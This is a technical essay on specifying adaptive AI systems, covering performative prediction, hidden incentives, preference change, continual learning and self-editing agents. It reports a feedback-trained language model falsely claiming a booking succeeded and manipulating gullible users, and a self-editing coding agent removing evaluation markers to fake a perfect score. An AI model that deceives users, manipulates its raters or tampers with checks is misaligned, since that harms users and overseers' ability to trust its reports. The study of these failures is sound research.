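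OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

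## When the system changes its own environment or goals

OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the earlier one within days. If OpenAI had kept training the flattering version on users' ratings, the model would have learned from people it was also influencing. The specification "adapts to users" doesn't cover this case, because what the users want would depend partly on the system. Any specification of the form "adapts to environment E" has this problem when E depends on what the system does.

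Marking a variable "influenced" covers one of the four sources of change that Behdin and colleagues list. But a reader can't tell from that label where the system and its environment will end up, or whether the system does better by pushing the environment in a particular direction.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on which model θ is in use, and D is called the distribution map. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a notation that separates the model that shapes the data from the model under evaluation:

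J(φ, θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(φ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model would produce:

Stable: θ_S = arg min J(θ_S, θ), over all θ

Optimal: θ_O = arg min J(θ, θ), over all θ

The goal of retraining is a stable model. Each round fits a new model to the data that arose under the previous one, so θ_{t+1} is the θ that minimizes J(θ_t, θ).

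For example, imagine an online shop that publishes the probability q that a product will sell out that day. Customers hurry when the figure is high, so the true probability is p = 0.2 + 0.5q. The shop starts by publishing 0 and retrains on the results:

| Round | Published probability | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
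| 2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| Limit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

The forecast approaches 0.4, where it is exactly right. But the expected error rises in every round, even though each new model fits the latest data better than the model it replaces. The error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = 0.2 + 0.1q

so it is lowest at q = 0. A system that optimized over the whole loop would publish 0 every day. Products would then sell out 20% of the time instead of 40%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The forecast would be wrong by 20 percentage points, but its expected error would be 0.20 instead of 0.24.

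"Minimize squared error on sell-outs" could describe either system. One adapts to the customers it has, while the other changes how they shop.

### When retraining settles down

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, restates the condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point:

ε < γ / β

Here γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the model's parameters change (the loss must be strongly convex, or bowl-shaped). β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. ε is the sensitivity of the environment, defined by

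W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

for every pair of models, where W is the least average distance one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. For squared error in the shop example, γ and β are both 2. A change in q changes the probability of a sell-out by half as much, so ε is 0.5. The condition holds because 0.5 is less than 1, and the distance to the stable point halves with each round.

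If any of the three assumptions fails, the theorem guarantees nothing. For example, drivers might respond to a traffic forecast so strongly that when the forecast probability of a jam is q, the actual probability is 1 − q. A forecast of 0.2 then attracts enough drivers to make a jam 80% likely. The retrained model forecasts 0.8, drivers stay away, and the probability drops to 0.2. A forecast of 0.5 would be stable, but with each retraining the forecast keeps switching between 0.2 and 0.8.

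Neural networks generally don't satisfy the convexity assumption. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the framework so that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than on its parameters. This suits networks better, since customers see only the published figure.

A specification should also state how often the model is released, as well as how often it is updated. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) distinguishes between updating a model's parameters, which leaves the data distribution unchanged, and deploying the new model, which shifts it. If the shop makes a thousand updates overnight and publishes one figure in the morning, customers respond only to that figure.

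Even when retraining converges, the result can depend on where it started. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability q of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

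The forecast is exactly right at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. By this formula, retraining from a forecast of 0.59 eventually leads to 0.1, while retraining from 0.61 leads to 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so neither the error nor the accuracy of the probabilities distinguishes a bank that will probably survive from one that will probably fail. Minimizing squared error over the loop would be worse, because the system would announce a run with certainty. That makes a run 94.6% likely and lowers the error to 0.054.

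Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases in which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. For events with two possible outcomes, they design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, as long as the forecast's influence is bounded. They show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs a class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate a two-outcome event.

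### How an outer loop finds the incentive

Ordinary retraining doesn't push the shop's forecast to 0 because it treats the data as given. The full effect of a small increase in q on the error is

2(q − p) + 0.5(1 − 2q)

The term 2(q − p) measures how well the forecast fits the present data, and retraining stops when it reaches zero. The term 0.5(1 − 2q) comes from the change in customers' behaviour, and retraining leaves it out. At q = 0.4 this second term equals 0.1, so a lower forecast would reduce the error.

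Now suppose the shop's staff try three versions for a month each, publishing 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and keep the one with the lowest error. The versions' expected errors are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, so the staff will probably keep the one that publishes 0. Nobody has changed the loss or told the system to influence customers. The staff's comparison includes the effect that retraining leaves out, because they measure each version's error after customers have responded to it.

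*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this problem experimentally. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. The outer loop in the experiments was population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

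In one of two very simple tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer for both is zero. But if its prediction for one of them is above 0.5, the other number has no variance at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended answer gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to that error but removes 1, for a total of about 1.25. Gradient descent reduces only the current step's error, so it moves the prediction towards zero. But the outer loop copies whichever learners have the lowest error at the end of an interval, and these may be the ones that made their own task easier.

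The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5. The researchers specified that the learner should consider only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up current reward to improve its own future environment.

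Without an outer loop, the basic algorithms almost never exploited the incentive in either test, but they often did with population-based training and large populations. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection also made exploitation more common.

The incentive can also be revealed without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and gave future rewards no weight. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets −0.5 when it defects, because it also defected the time before, and 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the time before. Cooperation therefore looks better, even though the learner isn't planning ahead.

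The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes its environment easier soon moves on, so another learner gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the normal level in both tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time with a population of ten and selection after every step.

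Context swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation. A recommender had to predict which type of article a user would click on. Showing an article increased the user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, typically until only one type remained. Population-based training increased these changes only in recommenders with over 60% accuracy, which suggests that a weak system can pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

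The researchers built the possibility of influence into each of these toy experiments, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in deployed systems. They do show that two systems with the same loss can adapt to different things, because the learning algorithm determines which ways of reducing the loss a system can find. Krueger and colleagues conclude that performance metrics are "incomplete specifications". The update-rule field therefore has to include every outer loop, such as automatic tuning or a monthly meeting where staff choose between versions.

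### Language models that influence their raters

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a related incentive in a language model. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, they collected new conversations between the latest version and other language models playing the users.

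The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant simulated experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

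The smoking case is closest to the shop's forecast, because the model changes what people do and so changes the feedback it gets. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. In their single-turn therapy conversations, the model instead exploited people who already rewarded bad advice. When only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with the rest. The targeted users' background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than real people would be.

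A provider that watched only average behaviour could miss this manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

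*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that continually updates a model on feedback from users who don't encourage bad behaviour. Qwen3 8B, a small language model, simulates these users, who praise an answer in general terms or state harmless preferences about style, and who accept refusals. If misalignment can still build up under these conditions, according to the title, excluding gullible and malicious users from the data would not be enough to prevent it.

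### Whose preferences, and at what time

A system can also change the standard that people use to judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual decision process to allow for this. At each step t the person has a cognitive state θ_t, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a reward function R that depends on it. An action can change both the outside world, s, and the person:

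T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The same action can now have several rewards, depending on which version of the person evaluates it.

In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. By his original preferences, each exposure is worth −100. Once he believes the theories, each is worth 100. If the system shows them to him ten times, the total depends on which preferences it uses:

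| Preferences used | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 × (−100) | −1,000 |
| Current at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 | 800 |
| Final | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but it can also prevent legitimate change. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing him the theories. If he later loses interest, it will try to draw him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the system regularly may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the theories while he still believes them.

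Initial preferences can also favour influence that makes someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then hate the life. If his initial ambition is the standard, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there.

Using current preferences lets the system accept one bad rating in exchange for many good ones later, even though it seems to respect the person living through each moment. In Bob's case, this trade raises the total rating whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead. Using final preferences gives the system even more freedom, since Bob's original objection is ignored. The argument for it is that people often judge better in hindsight, but this is less convincing when the system has shaped the hindsight.

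Developers who don't explicitly choose which preferences a system should optimize for may still make that choice through their training method. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize clicks over time roughly follow users' current preferences. Learning a reward model once and then optimizing it can amount to using initial preferences, while standard training on human comparisons of finished answers is closest to using final preferences. These correspondences depend on simplifying assumptions.

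Shortening the system's planning horizon is only a partial solution. It rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, which would protect Bob. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare five other standards:

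| Standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural development |
| Current preferences, with no influence on how they develop | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Immediate reward only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
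| Do only what every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

The last of these is their own proposal, which also rejects a policy if another acceptable one would be better for some version of the person and worse for none. It is attractive because no version of the person ends up worse off than without the system. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, which is probably right. But if the system instead encouraged Bob to exercise, which he hated at first and later enjoyed, the rule would still allow only inaction given the same numbers, although many people would be glad of the encouragement. The two cases are mathematically identical, so someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

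The examples prove that each standard can fail, but not that it often does. A student wants the help desk to fix her login almost regardless of how her preferences change, so the choice of standard hardly matters there. It matters much more for companions, tutors and news feeds. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows each person's preferences, how they change and what would happen without the system. Real designers know much less, which makes it harder to choose a standard.

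Later work has refined the question without settling it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral judgements change over time. It suggests following a change that reflects better-formed preferences, but possibly ignoring one that arises because the person has stopped considering all the information. The distinction is sensible, but a developer who sees only the ratings can't easily apply it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at several levels. Someone may want fast food tonight and better health this year, and tonight's choice alone would misrepresent the longer-term aim. If preferences form partly through interaction with the system, the system also helps to produce the signals it is optimizing.

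### What to write instead

"Adapts to environment E" should become a description of the loop, the influence the system may have, and the standard that applies to it. For the shop's forecast and an invented news recommender, the entries might read:

| Entry | Sell-out forecast | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The loop | The published figure affects purchases, which affect sell-outs and the next day's training data | Recommended articles affect readers' interests, which affect clicks and the nightly update |
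| Outer loops | Staff choose between versions every month | Software tunes the learning rate every week |
| What the system may influence | When customers buy, but only through accurate figures | What readers know, but not which party they support |
| Whose preferences, and when | Customers' wish for accurate figures, from a survey before launch | Interests that readers state when they join and can revise every six months |

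It is often right to let a system have some influence on its environment. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm that makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. By contrast, when a hospital treats a dangerous condition successfully, a model that learns from the hospital's records can misclassify the condition as safe.

The shop can measure how strong its loop is by varying the published figure at random. Suppose it publishes 0.3 for 1,000 products and 0.5 for another 1,000, and 350 of the first group and 450 of the second sell out. Raising the figure by 0.2 raised the sell-out rate by 0.1, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.71. That is below the limit of 1 for convergence, at least between those two figures. The test should be brief because it requires the shop to publish some figures it knows are wrong.

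The monthly comparison should also check how often products sell out at each published figure. The version that publishes 0 has the lowest squared error, but its products sell out 20% of the time, so it would fail this check.

For the recommender, the staff could show 1,000 randomly chosen new readers all articles in order of publication. Suppose that after six months, 12% of these readers mainly read about conspiracies, compared with 20% of 19,000 readers who joined at the same time and received recommendations. The recommender probably caused most of the eight-point difference. The estimate isn't exact, because readers in the two groups may send each other articles. The comparison also can't show whether the influence was legitimate, so the specification has to name who decides that and which of the readers' preferences they will judge it by.

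## When structure, memory and update rule cannot be told apart

A news recommender that changes its readers is hard to separate from its environment, and the parts within a system can also be hard to separate from one another. A specification has separate fields for structures, memory and update rule. These are easy to fill in for the help desk, because its weights, notes and training program are separate files. For other systems, several divisions may fit equally well, so that the writer has to choose one, or none may fit, because the same numbers store past inputs, produce the answers and determine how the system learns from the next input.

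### One agent, many readings

In their 2023 definition of continual reinforcement learning, Abel and colleagues treat an agent as a function λ of everything that has happened so far:

λ : H → Δ(A)

H is the set of histories, as before, and λ gives the probability of each next action after a given history. The function does not separate weights from notes or from a training program. Such a function can describe both an assistant that retrains every Sunday and one that never changes.

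Two further objects bring learning into the picture. A basis Λ_B is any non-empty set of agents, and a learning rule σ picks one member of the basis for each history. The basis generates λ in an environment if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour exactly:

λ(h) = σ(h)(h) for every history h that can arise

On the right-hand side, σ maps the history to a member of the basis, and that member maps the same history to action probabilities. For a neural network, the natural basis has one agent for each possible setting of the weights, and gradient descent is the rule that moves from one setting to the next.

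The choice of basis can determine whether a system learns at all. Suppose a help-desk program looks up its answers in a fixed table with two rows, one for login problems and one for printers.

| Ticket | Answer | Basis of whole tables | Basis of single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Reset the password | Table 1 | Always "reset" |
| Printer | Restart it | Table 1 | Always "restart" |
| Login | Reset the password | Table 1 | Always "reset" |

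If the basis contains every possible table, the program picks Table 1 and keeps it forever. If the basis contains only two agents that each repeat a single answer, the learning rule switches between them whenever the ticket type changes and never settles on one. Both descriptions match every answer the program gives.

Abel and colleagues prove that every agent allows such readings. For any agent λ and any environment, infinitely many bases generate λ without containing it. For example, if the possible histories are numbered, a basis can have one agent that copies λ on even-numbered histories and does something else on odd ones, and a second that does the reverse. Neither is λ, but a rule that picks the first agent on even-numbered histories and the second on odd ones reproduces λ exactly. The same construction works with any larger number of base agents that take turns copying λ.

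The formal definition of continual reinforcement learning depends on this choice. An agent reaches a basis if, after at least one possible history, it behaves like one member of that basis forever. It is a continual learning agent relative to a basis that generates it if it never reaches that basis. A problem is continual if all the best agents are continual learning agents relative to that basis. In the paper's example, the environment has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of switching between ten decision problems. Over 250 runs, a Q-learning agent with a constant learning rate earned more reward than one whose learning rate shrank to zero. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, since any policy the second agent settles on becomes wrong at the next switch.

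But if we add the best agents to the basis, the problem is no longer continual (apart from a minor exception), even though the environment, the rewards and the agents' behaviour haven't changed. Each best agent now matches a member of the basis from the start, so by definition it has already finished searching.

Abel and colleagues deny that this makes their definition empty. They conjecture that any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary reference point. They add that designers don't choose a basis freely, because the number of weights depends on what they can build and the learning rule has to be efficient. This is a good answer for the team that built the system, but it doesn't help an outsider who sees only conversations. There is also no standard list of an agent's parts to use instead. Abel and colleagues note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers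 struggle to define even the difference between "model-based" and "model-free" agents.

No general test can replace the missing information, even given a complete mathematical description of the agent and its environment. The 2023 paper proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a basis generates an agent. For example, an environment could run a computer program step by step, while an agent does nothing until the program halts and then presses a button. A basis whose only member always does nothing generates this agent exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Whether an agent ever reaches a basis is also undecidable. Both questions may still be easy to answer for particular systems.

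### Agency depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, the 2025 paper, extends the argument from learning to agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Abel and colleagues start from four conditions for agency and claim that each depends on a choice by the observer:

| Condition | What the observer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is distinct from its surroundings | A boundary | A stick can count as part of the person who wields it |
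| Its actions originate inside it | The variables in the causal model | A falling wall looks like the source of its own fall if the model leaves out the wrecking ball |
| It pursues a goal | A rule for which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°" |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | The lookup program above |

These choices together make up a reference frame. Each claim draws on earlier work, such as Jiang's result that an agent's optimal policy can depend on the boundary. The claim about goals draws on the result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

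Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have not defined a reference frame mathematically or proved the general claim. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest judging frames by how well they predict or explain. This matters for a specification because some frames are more useful than others. The odd-and-even basis, for example, doesn't help predict what happens when someone deletes a file.

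### What an intervention can settle

Suppose three assistants gave an old address for the library portal until Monday, when a user corrected them. All three have given the new address since. One stored the correction in its weights, another in a note, and the third in both. If they respond identically to every possible history, they are the same function λ, and no conversation can distinguish them. An auditor with the design documents and access to the files can:

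| What the auditor does | Correction in the weights | Correction in a note | Correction in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empties the notes | New address | Old address | New address |
| Restores last week's weights | Old address | New address | New address |
| Does both | Old address | Old address | Old address |

The documents identify which files to change, and changing those files tests whether the documents are right. The last row is necessary because the first two alone would suggest that the third assistant had stored the correction somewhere else. Interventions also narrow down what a system's goal could be. For example, turning the dial to 22° distinguishes a working thermostat from one stuck at 20°.

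Some labels remain a matter of convention. The optimizer's running average m, which the help desk's inventory listed separately, counts as memory because it stores past gradients. It is also part of the update rule because it helps determine the next weight change, and it counts as a structure because experience changes it. An auditor can reset m and measure the effect, but the result won't show which field m belongs in. Since m has its own file, the writer can list it once and refer to it in the other fields.

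### In-context learning

A language model with frozen weights can still learn from its prompt. If three example tickets use "portal" to mean the library website, the model will probably interpret the word the same way in a fourth ticket.

As the model reads, its attention layers save two sets of intermediate numbers, or activations, for each token. These are the token's key and value. When a later token arrives, attention compares it with the saved keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best. The saved keys and values are a memory of the prompt, but they also change how the model responds to the next ticket, as a change in the weights would. The calculation that reads each ticket also saves its keys and values, so no separate program performs the update.

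Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, made the comparison with weights exact. In a transformer, the attention layer passes its result to a small network called an MLP. Let a be that result when the model reads only the question, a_C the result when it reads the context too, and W the MLP's first weight matrix. The context then has the same effect on the MLP as this change to W:

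ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives W·a_C, which is what the MLP would have calculated with the context. For example, let W = (2, 3), a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 1). The result is 2 without the context and 5 with it. The formula gives ΔW = (3, 0), and the changed weights (5, 3) produce 5 from the question alone.

The result extends beyond the simplest models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses the updates in every block of a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, but leaves language models for future work. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves that an exact weight change exists for a block modelled on Google's Gemma, as long as certain intermediate values are not zero.

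The equivalent weight change depends on the question, so the equivalence doesn't show that in-context learning is just a form of weight training. If another question has a = (0, 1) and a_C = (1, 1), the output with the context is again 5, but the weights (5, 3) without it give only 3. This question needs ΔW = (0, 2). Saving one of these changes would therefore not preserve what the model learned from the prompt. The formula also works for any context, including nonsense, so it doesn't explain why good examples improve the answers. Dherin and colleagues claim only that the mechanism may help explain in-context learning.

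The weights file is the same before and after a session, and the keys and values last until the session ends or the software drops them. A specification can record both facts in a single "session state" entry and refer to it from the structures, update-rule and memory fields.

### Learning at several speeds

In ordinary use, some parts of a transformer change with every token and others never change. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose adding parts that change at rates in between. They rank the parts of a system by update frequency, the number of updates per data point, and assign attention an infinite frequency and the MLP layers a frequency of zero. They count every update that an input causes as memory, so in their view memory is spread through all the parameters.

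Behrouz and colleagues use this view to redescribe much of machine learning. Gradient descent with a running average becomes two nested learning processes, one that stores gradients and one that changes the weights. Pre-training becomes in-context learning with the whole training set as the context. They conclude that there is no clear line between training and use. An ordinary transformer's weights stop changing on release, so engineers can describe it this way or divide it in the usual way. The new description becomes hard to avoid only for a system built to keep updating at every level.

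Their continuum memory system is built that way. It replaces one MLP with a chain of them, each updated on its own schedule. If a block has parameters θ and a schedule of C tokens, then after every C tokens

θ ← θ − (sum of the learning rate times the error signal over those tokens)

and between those moments θ stays constant. Suppose a chain has three blocks and a user corrects the system at token 5 (the schedules are invented):

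| Block | Updates every | First update that includes the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 tokens | Token 10 |
| Middle | 100 tokens | Token 100 |
| Slow | 1,000 tokens | Token 1,000 |

If the staff reset the fast block at token 50, no block contains the correction. But the next updates of the middle and slow blocks still include the error signal from token 5, so the correction returns at token 100 unless the staff delete that signal too. If they wait until token 150 to reset the fast block, the middle block already contains the correction. Behrouz and colleagues consider this an advantage, because knowledge that one block has lost may survive in another and return. But it also means that a deletion procedure can pass its test at token 50 and fail at token 100.

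Their full design, Hope, puts a self-modifying module in front of the chain. The module contains several memories, and each memory M changes by the same rule:

M_t = M_{t−1}(α_t I − η_t k_t k_tᵀ) − η_t ∇L(M_{t−1}; k_t, v_t)

Here k_t is a key calculated from the current token, and v_t is the value that the memory should associate with the key. L measures the error, ∇L is its gradient, I is the identity matrix, η_t is the learning rate, and α_t controls how much of the old memory remains. In most systems a developer sets η_t and α_t. In Hope, other memories in the module produce them from the current token, and the rule above updates those memories too. Each memory also generates its own target value v_t.

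A much simpler system shows why the three fields then merge. Let it answer with a number w and correct itself towards the right answer y by

w ← w + r(y − w)

where earlier experience has set r. Two copies both answer 0 today, but one has r = 0.1 and the other r = 0.5. After a correction with y = 1, they answer 0.1 and 0.5. The number r is memory in Holland's sense, because it records past experience that today's answers don't reveal. It is also a structure that experience has changed and part of the rule for the next change. Moving r to a separate file would not make it belong to only one field.

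Some parts of Hope are still fixed. Its designers chose the form of the equation and the update schedules, and the calculation that produces queries (the vectors used to look things up in memory) does not adapt. To speed up training, Hope processes tokens in chunks and calculates each chunk's keys, values and learning rates from the state at the end of the previous chunk. A developer can therefore save and compare complete states between chunks.

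Behrouz and colleagues tested the approach on three text-classification benchmarks in which new classes arrive over time, including one with 150 kinds of request and another with 77 kinds of banking query. A Hope-based model had the best accuracy of the methods compared, which included in-context learning. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds offline phases that consolidate recent learning, and tests models that learn to translate two languages in succession. Plain in-context learning largely fell back to its pre-trained performance. Hope retained much more, and the version with the most consolidation stages nearly matched its results from learning each language separately. These results are good evidence that learning at several speeds helps retention. They don't measure whether anyone can find or remove a particular memory, and the design probably makes that harder.

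### Systems that edit themselves

In 2025, Zweiger and colleagues published SEAL, a method that lets a language model write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and a training program then adjusts the model's weights on that text. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the texts that lead to better answers. On questions about passages the model could no longer see, accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% for training on the passages alone. *Language Models Need Sleep* uses SEAL as a baseline.

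The weights in SEAL are a structure that the update changes, but they also produce the data for the next update. Suppose the help desk used this method and its model rewrote "the portal closes on 5 May" with the date 15 May. The update would train the model on that error, and the changed weights would then produce the next training data. The inputs field should therefore list the text that the model writes as well as "university announcements", and the staff should keep the original announcements to check that text against.

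The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues also presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code while the weights of its underlying language model stay frozen. A benchmark tests each new version, and an archive keeps working versions as starting points for further changes. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent uses the same program to repair other software and to write its next version, so a change to its structure can also change its update rule.

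The most important distinction here is between what the agent can edit and what is used to evaluate it. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports, although the instructions forbade changing them. The agent could change this evidence even though it could not change the scoring program, so the limits field should list both among the things no update may change.

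### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the general form of this difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her and has no fixed input and output channels. She can reason about and improve herself, but she may also change her goals by mistake.

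Standard theories describe agents like Alexei. They choose the action with the best result, which requires a function from actions to results. For Emmy, her own choice is just another fact about the world. If she already knows that she won't take action A, she assigns it a probability of zero, and the usual formula for the probability of result B given A becomes

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0/0

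A self-editing help desk that tried to predict its own updates could face the same problem. If it were certain that it would reject an update, it couldn't use this formula to work out what accepting the update would have done.

A coding agent is in a more practical version of Emmy's situation, because its notes and code are files on the same disk as its work. If someone asks it to free some space and it deletes an old folder containing its notes, it acts on its environment and changes its own memory at the same time. If two copies of the agent share those notes, the deletion also changes the other copy's memory, so the files alone don't determine the boundary between the two systems.

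Demski and Garrabrant's survey, which they call informal, describes obstacles without solving them, and many concern how an agent should reason about itself. The people who write a specification are usually in a better position than the agent, because they can stop the machine, copy its disk and deny it access to certain files. They lose this advantage if the agent can change the software that stops it or the records they rely on. The boundary around a self-editing system therefore depends mostly on permissions, which the developers have to enforce.

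### What to write when the fields merge

If structures, update rule and memory can't be separated, the writer can describe them together. Let z_t again stand for everything the system carries over. Two functions then describe the whole system:

y_t = G(z_t, x_t) and z_{t+1} = F(z_t, x_t)

G gives the answer y_t to input x_t, and F gives the next state. Neither function requires a decision about which part of z is memory. Written this broadly, though, they fit any system, so they need details that someone can check. For an invented help desk that runs on a Hope-like model, the joint entry might read:

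| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Joint state | Three blocks with the error signals waiting for their next updates, the self-modifying memories and the session's recent tokens, all saved in one file every hour |
| Timescales | The blocks update every 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, and the session's tokens disappear when it ends |
| Permitted changes | Inputs may move the learning rate between 0 and 0.1, but only staff may change the schedules or the test cases |
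| Effects of interventions | Loading Monday's file restores Monday's answers, and a learning rate and decay of zero stop the blocks and memories from changing |

The predictions in the last row can turn out to be false. If the staff load Monday's file and the answers still differ by more than random variation, something outside the file has changed. The setting that stops learning is especially useful because it lets the staff compare a frozen copy with one that keeps learning. The remaining fields keep their separate entries.

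### When is a rough division good enough?

Engineers might reply that no real system divides perfectly and that approximate divisions usually work, which is true of most help desks. Old tickets affect a language model's weights, and those weights affect the notes it writes, but staff can still delete a bad note and expect better answers. A division is good enough if people can use it to predict the effects of the changes they intend to make, over the period that matters to them.

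Differences in timescale often justify such a division. In the three-block example, the slow block updates at most once during a 500-token conversation. When the staff study a single conversation, they can for most purposes call that block "structure" and the faster ones "memory", but they can't do so over a month.

A rough test of whether two parts are separate is to change each one alone and then both together. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly. It scores 84% when only its notes are emptied, and 80% when only last month's weights are restored. If the two parts contribute separately, making both changes should lower the score by about 6 + 10 = 16 points, to 74%. A score of 73% would be consistent with that, given the sampling error. A score of 50% would mean that the effect of changing one part depends strongly on the state of the other, perhaps because both contain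 the same information. The staff should then test and restore them together, even though they are separate files.

A division that passes this test may still be too imprecise for deleting someone's data, because a trace too small to affect the average score can contain a person's address. Relying on it is also risky when the system can edit the boundary between the parts, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers. In both cases a rare error can matter more than a good average score, so developers need separate copies, enforced permissions or a design that keeps the parts apart.

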